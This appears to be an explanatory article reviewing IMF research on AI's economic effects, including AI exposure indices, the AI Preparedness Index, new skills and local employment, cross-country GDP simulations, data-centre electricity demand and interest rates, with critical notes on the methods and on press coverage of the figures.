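Wage inequality falls in the low-complementarity scenario because high earners are more exposed to AI and it does little to help them in their work. They still gain overall because they own most of the capital, and its return rises. Wealth inequality therefore increases in all three scenarios.

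Everyone gains in the high-productivity scenario because output grows enough to make up for labour's smaller share. Suppose workers receive £65 of £100 of output, and their share then drops to 59.5 percent. They receive about £65.50 if output grows to £110, hardly more than before, and about £69 if it grows to £116.

The 16 percent is largely an assumption, however. The team set the productivity boost so that output per worker would grow about 1.5 percentage points faster each year for ten years, which compounds to about 16 percent. They took this rate from the lower end of estimates based on individual firms, but gains in a few firms need not spread to a whole economy. The model also assumes that people supply a fixed amount of labour, so displacement lowers their pay but never leaves them without work for long. The results on inequality are more informative than those on output, because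 they show which assumptions would make AI help or hurt low earners.

### The AI Preparedness Index

The note's other new measure, the AI Preparedness Index, scores 125 countries on how ready they are to adopt AI. It has four parts: digital infrastructure; skills and labour market policies; innovation and economic integration; and regulation and ethics. Each part averages several indicators, which the team first rescaled:

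score = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The index is the simple average of the four parts. A country with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.575.

Richer countries are generally better prepared for AI. Cazzaniga and colleagues conclude that low-income countries should first invest in digital infrastructure and skills, while advanced economies should concentrate on innovation and regulation. They advise all countries to retrain workers at risk and maintain a safety net.

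The team acknowledges that equal weights can hide a serious weakness. Good laws, for example, can offset poor internet access in the average, even though a firm without a connection cannot use AI. An alternative statistical weighting gave almost identical results. Because there was little AI adoption in 2024 to compare the index with, the team correlated its parts with the share of workers in information and communications. In Melina's slides, the correlations range from 0.12 to 0.63 within country groups. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which countries have a digital economy, but the note contains no direct evidence that it predicts the use of AI.

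### Limits of the exposure figures

The headline figures' main weakness is that they depend on a ranking. Because the dividing line is the median, half of all occupations count as highly exposed by definition. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the figure would be 50 percent in every country. The figure for advanced economies means that 60 percent of their workers are in occupations in the top half of the ranking. If AI became twice as good at everything, every score and the median would double, and the figure would still be 60 percent.

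In 2023, Pizzinelli and colleagues warned that the index is "not apt to provide a headline figure" for the number of exposed workers, and that attempting one would be imprudent because AI was changing so fast. The 2024 note repeats that its measures are relative, but still opens with such a figure. The comparison between rich and poor countries is sounder than the totals.

The finding that about half of exposed jobs are at risk has a similar problem. Exposure and complementarity are only weakly correlated across occupations (0.17), so splitting complementarity at its median was always likely to divide the exposed jobs roughly in half. Without the component for education and training, the correlation falls to −0.21. The case that exposed workers are well protected therefore depends partly on the assumption that long training helps people work alongside AI.

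Complementarity could also fade as people come to trust AI. Pizzinelli and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight between 0 and 1. With the invented scores, the gap between the judge and the telemarketer is 0.27 at a weight of 1, half that at 0.5, and zero at 0. The 2024 note suggests that patients in countries with few doctors may be glad to consult an AI.

The underlying scores are also old. Felten and colleagues designed their index for "narrow" AI, which finds patterns and makes predictions. Pizzinelli and colleagues think this includes language models and image generators, but not software that acts autonomously. The index predates today's AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Agents could change which occupations rank highest, and a job that seemed safe because it requires frequent decisions may be less safe.

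Another assumption is that people in the same occupation do the same tasks everywhere. The task data come from the US, and an accountant in a poor country may do much more of the work on paper. *Workers’ exposure to AI across development stages*, a study that estimates tasks country by country, puts exposure about 0.8 US standard deviations lower in low-income countries than in high-income ones, largely because of differences within occupations. If that is right, the note understates the gap between rich and poor countries.

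Cazzaniga and colleagues acknowledged many of these limits. They said their exposure analysis holds the size of each sector and the tasks in each job fixed, which makes it more useful for the short and medium term. It leaves out the cost and speed of adoption, trade between countries, and new kinds of work. They also noted that employers may need fewer workers in a high-complementarity job if AI makes those workers much more productive. A count of exposed jobs is best read as a guide to where change is likely, and does not estimate the net number of jobs lost or gained.

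### The same figures in October 2026

Almost three years later, on October 15, 2026, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, repeated these numbers, writing that roughly 40 percent of jobs worldwide and about 60 percent in advanced economies are exposed to AI. Her blog post, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026), links to the 2024 note. She also used the AI Preparedness Index to argue that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries. She did not treat exposure as a forecast, and wrote that it was too early to predict the effect on employment.

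The 40 and 60 percent figures come from a ranking that the authors made before AI improved greatly, so they are not a current measure of what AI can do.

Press coverage has also made the figures less precise. The headline of allAfrica's *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026), a Nigerian newspaper's report on a panel at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok, applies the advanced-economy figure to the whole world, although the article correctly gives 40 percent. According to the article, Georgieva said exposure was lower in low-income countries, at 23 percent, because they were adopting AI more slowly. That explanation does not fit the 2024 measure, which does not account for adoption.

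The 23 percent figure is hard to trace, because the note gives 26 percent and Georgieva's blog post has no figure for low-income countries. IMF staff may have updated the calculation. In the 2024 data, the highly exposed share ranges from about 4 to 46 percent among low-income countries, and the average is weighted by working-age population. A new survey in one large country, or a change in the list of countries, could move the average by three points. Georgieva may also have misspoken, or the reporter may have misheard.

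## What has he published and said about AI since 2024?

Since the 2024 note, Melina has co-written at least three working papers on AI, all from 2025, and a Staff Discussion Note published in January 2026. The working papers use models to project how AI could affect growth, electricity prices and interest rates. The 2026 note, *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future*, looks at what has already happened to pay and jobs. It finds that wages and employment rose where employers asked for new skills. AI skills, however, brought no overall gain in employment, and where they spread, employment was lower in the occupations that the 2024 note had marked as vulnerable.

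### How the 2026 note finds new skills

Jaumotte and colleagues used data from Lightcast, a company that collects job postings from more than 220,000 websites and records the skills they mention, using a catalogue of over 30,000 skills. The team called a skill new if less than 1 percent of the US postings that listed it between 2010 and 2024 dated from 2010–11, after adjusting for changes in the number of postings. Power BI, a program that turns data into charts, counts as new under this definition, but the database language SQL does not.

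About 1 in 10 job postings in advanced economies lists at least one new skill, compared with about 1 in 20 in the two emerging markets studied, Brazil and South Africa. More than half of the new skills are in information technology. New skills usually appear first in the United States, then reach Britain and Denmark two to four months later and Brazil and South Africa eight or nine months later.

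The definition covers new products as well as new abilities. Microsoft Edge, a web browser, had the second-largest increase of any new skill in US postings in 2024. Germany's top five included milling cutters and industrial dishwashers, neither of which is a recent invention. These cases probably have little effect on the averages, but a "new skill" is often just familiarity with recent software.

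### Pay and jobs where new skills spread

Job postings that ask for a new skill offer 3 to 3.4 percent more pay in the US and the UK. For postings that ask for four or more, the premium is 8.5 percent in the US and 15.1 percent in the UK. Jaumotte and colleagues compared postings from the same year, county, industry and detailed occupation, and allowed for the number of skills listed. But they did not compare postings from the same firm, and they found that firms asking for new skills tend to be larger and more productive. Such firms may pay more regardless of the skills they ask for.

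To study effects beyond the individual job, the team compared US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, from 2013 to 2023. They measured each zone's exposure to new skills as follows:

exposure = sum over occupations of (share of local workers in 2000 × rise in the share of postings asking for new skills)

If that share rises by 10 points in computing jobs and 1 point in all others, a city with 20 percent of its workers in computing scores 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, while a town with 5 percent scores 1.45.

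Comparing wages in the two places could still mislead, because a local boom might both raise pay and lead firms to ask for new skills. The team therefore predicted each zone's adoption from the skills requested in 2013 job advertisements in California and the UK, which a later boom in Ohio could not have changed.

On this basis, a 1-point rise in the share of postings with new skills raises local wages by 2.3 percent and employment by 1.3 percent. The actual rise was 3.3 points, which implies gains of about 7.6 percent in wages and 4.3 percent in employment. The estimated effect on population is larger still, at 5.3 percent. Many of the extra jobs may therefore have gone to people who moved in, in which case part of the local gain was a loss to the regions they left.

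High-skilled workers gained most. Low-skilled workers gained too, probably because better-paid neighbours spent more on local services. The effects on middle-skilled office and manual jobs were small and statistically insignificant. In Germany, where the data cover only 2019–23, wages rose by 0.9 percent for each point. Employment there did not change significantly overall, but it fell in regions with few union members.

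The method makes a causal reading of the US results plausible but not certain. The team controlled for education and industry, but places that had many professionals in 2000 may still have prospered for other reasons.

### Why AI skills look different

The team used an OpenAI language model to identify which new skills involve AI. Some are developer skills, for building AI systems, and others are user skills, for working with tools such as ChatGPT. AI skills appeared in less than 1 percent of US postings before 2015 and in almost 5 percent by the first half of 2025. US postings offer over 8 percent more pay when they list developer skills, but only about 2 percent more when they list user skills.

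To study employment, Jaumotte and colleagues tracked places before and after AI skills appeared in local job postings, and compared them with places where the skills had not yet appeared. After five years, a 1-point rise in demand for AI skills was associated with 6.3 percent lower employment in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, such as telemarketing. Demand in these occupations rose by 0.57 points, which gives the published figure of 3.6 percent lower employment (6.3 × 0.57). They found no significant effect in highly exposed occupations with high complementarity.

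The 3.6 percent is the predicted effect of a typical increase in demand for AI skills. The note's summary describes it more loosely, as a gap between regions with more and less demand for those skills. *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work* (Georgieva 2026), published the same day as the note, describes it the same way.

The estimate also mainly reflects the spread of machine learning in the 2010s rather than the effect of current AI systems on employment. The employment data end in 2023, so only places where AI skills had arrived by 2018 can show a five-year effect. Some of these places will have added generative AI skills by 2023, but ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

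The evidence that AI skills caused the lower employment is weaker than the evidence for new skills in general. Jaumotte and colleagues did not use early adoption elsewhere to predict where AI skills would spread, so the result assumes that employment would otherwise have followed the same path in places where the skills arrived early and places where they arrived late. The pandemic makes this doubtful, because it emptied offices in some cities much more than in others. Employment was also 4 to 5 percent lower in occupations with low exposure to AI one and three years after the skills arrived. They suggest that job losses in exposed occupations spilled over, but something else may have hurt these places. They mostly write that AI skills are "linked" to lower employment.

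### Other evidence on jobs, to late 2026

Jaumotte and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers since ChatGPT's release. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In another 2025 study, Hosseini and Lichtinger found less entry-level hiring in the US. These results fit the concern about young workers in the 2026 note, but they don't confirm its 3.6 percent figure, which covers workers of all ages and mostly earlier technology.

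In France, by contrast, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that firms that adopt AI are more likely to expand hiring. Jaumotte and colleagues reply that adopters may be taking business from rivals that then cut jobs, and that a study of adopters alone would miss those job losses. This is a good reason to study whole regions, but it does not show that such losses occurred in France.

In October 2026 Georgieva wrote that "so far, there is no apparent impact on the job market". In the same post she cited IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand had fallen by about 10 percent in highly exposed occupations. In January she had publicised the 3.6 percent figure and the fall in entry-level hiring.

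These statements are compatible if she meant the job market as a whole. Occupations with high exposure and low complementarity make up about 30 percent of employment. A 3.6 percent fall in those occupations would lower total employment by about 1.1 percent over five years if no other jobs replaced the lost ones, and ordinary workforce growth could easily hide that. The evidence so far suggests that AI has harmed some groups, especially beginners in exposed jobs, without a visible fall in total employment.

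### Which countries lack new skills

The 2026 note also compares countries' likely demand for new skills with their supply. The team estimated demand from each country's mix of occupations and supply from its recent graduates' fields of study, using US data on how common new skills are in each occupation and field. In Sweden, the Netherlands and Brazil, demand is high relative to supply, so the authors recommend more training and science education. For Ireland, Poland and Australia, where supply is high relative to demand, they recommend helping firms innovate and borrow so that they can use the available skills.

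The rankings are rough because they assume that an economics graduate in Brazil has the same new skills as one in the US. They also count only a country's own graduates, so Luxembourg appears to have the worst shortage even though it already fills many of these jobs with foreign workers.

### Who gains from AI in a world model

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, examine how AI might change the income gap between countries. The seven authors, again including Melina, began with total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. They took a ten-year gain from the UK simulations behind the 2024 note and scaled it for each region:

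TFP gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

Preparedness is the region's score on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, and exposure is its share of workers in highly exposed occupations. Access is 1 if the region can freely obtain chips, data and other AI technology. Because the terms multiply, a region with half the benchmark's preparedness and half the benchmark's exposure gets a quarter of the benchmark's productivity gain. If access falls to 0.5, the region gets an eighth.

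The team then fed these gains into the IMF's general equilibrium model of the world economy, which adds the effects of investment, trade and government policy. Global GDP rises by 1.3 percent over ten years in the low scenario and nearly 4 percent in the high one.

| Region | AI preparedness | GDP gain, low scenario | GDP gain, high scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.77 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
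| Other advanced economies | 0.73 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 0.68 | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 0.64 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 0.50 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging markets in Asia and elsewhere | 0.50 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.35 | 0.9% | 2.7% |

According to the paper's abstract, the gain in advanced economies could be more than double that in low-income countries. In the table, the US gain is exactly double, and the gains in the other advanced economies are less than double. The abstract's claim is true only in comparison with a residual group of mostly poor countries, which gains 2.2 percent in the high scenario.

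If low-income countries and emerging markets other than China have only half the access to AI technology, their gains shrink by about 1 percentage point on average. If they instead match the best-prepared country in their peer group, the gap narrows but does not close.

The result that richer countries gain more is close to an assumption of the exercise, because the formula makes productivity depend on two measures on which they score higher. The size of the gains is also uncertain. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by about 0.7 percent in ten years, while Aghion and Simon Bunel's median estimate is 6.8 percent. They use the same framework but disagree about how many tasks AI will affect and how much it will save on each. Cerutti and colleagues chose 1.5 and 4.3 percent for the US. Even the higher figure is about what information technology contributed between 1995 and 2006.

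In the model's simulations, AI causes the dollar to lose some of its value in real terms. Normally, when export industries become more productive, they raise wages across the economy. Haircuts and other local services then cost more, and the country becomes more expensive relative to others, which economists call the Balassa-Samuelson effect. AI does the reverse in the simulated advanced economies because it greatly improves services that countries hardly trade, such as education and healthcare, and so makes them cheaper.

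On July 11, 2025, Melina discussed this research with Tim Phillips on the economics podcast VoxTalks, in an episode also called *The global impact of AI*. They talked about how exposed jobs in developing countries are to AI, whether these countries have the infrastructure to use it, and which policies would best prepare them.

Six weeks earlier, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and the rest of the team had answered these questions in *The global impact of AI*, a column for the website VoxEU. They repeat the 2024 note's advice that poorer countries should first build digital infrastructure and skills, and they add access to data to those priorities. They warn that AI could become "a new fault line in global development", but they see hope in cheaper models such as China's DeepSeek, and in M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system that reached people without bank accounts. M-Pesa is a limited precedent,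 since it works on a basic phone and many uses of AI need a good internet connection.

Melina presented the paper at the IMF's December 2025 workshop. Participants there also planned for AI that can perform many cognitive and manual tasks, which would be a much larger change than the paper's high scenario.

### Electricity for data centres

*Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) studies how AI's growing electricity use could affect prices and emissions. Melina and his co-authors take their demand forecasts from McKinsey and JP Morgan, which project that data centres' power use will grow by 22 percent a year in the US, 13 percent in Europe and 10 percent in China until 2030. At the US rate, power use would more than triple in six years. The team set the productivity of the computing sector in their model to match this growth, then calculated the effects.

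How much US electricity prices rise depends mainly on how easily supply can expand. With subsidies for renewable energy and no bottlenecks, they rise by 0.9 percent. If renewables grow no faster than in the recent past and investment in power lines is limited, they rise by 8.6 percent.

Under current policies, US carbon emissions increase by 5.5 percent and global emissions by 1.2 percent. According to the IMF's *AI Needs More Abundant Power Supplies to Keep Driving Economic Growth* (2025), the extra emissions from 2025 to 2030 total 1.7 billion tons, about as much as Italy's energy use produces in five years. Greener policies would cut this to 1.3 billion tons.

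Bogmans and colleagues consider the damage small beside AI's economic benefits. Modern Power Systems' *AI’s economic gains outweigh carbon cost says the IMF* reports their estimate as $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion, based on a cost of $39 per ton. At $200 per ton, the damage would be about five times as large. All these results also depend on the demand forecasts, which are very uncertain. Cheaper models use less power per task but also encourage people to use AI more.

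### Computing equipment and interest rates

In *From Servers to Rates* (2025), Melina and Stefania Villa ask what the investment boom in computing means for central banks. Most models have a single kind of capital, so a server and a warehouse affect workers in the same way. Melina and Villa's model of the US economy separates computing and communications equipment, including AI hardware and software, from other capital, which lets them vary how easily this equipment replaces labour.

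They found that this equipment has historically been only a moderate substitute for workers. They also found that innovations that make it easier to turn computing investment into productive capital raise both output and inflation. These innovations act more like a rise in demand than like a typical improvement in technology, which economists expect to lower prices. This is probably because firms rush to invest before the new capacity is ready.

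If the equipment mostly complements labour, output grows strongly and the natural rate of interest rises. The natural rate is the inflation-adjusted rate at which the economy runs at normal capacity with stable inflation. If it rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, a central bank that keeps its own inflation-adjusted rate at 1 percent is now stimulating the economy, so it needs to tighten. If the equipment mostly replaces labour, the same investment requires looser policy, probably because workers who earn less also spend less.

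A central bank therefore cannot set the right interest rate from the number of new data centres alone. Past data are an uncertain guide too, because AI may replace workers more easily than earlier computers did. The 2026 note's results for AI skills may reflect some replacement of workers in vulnerable occupations, but they do not settle the question for the whole economy.
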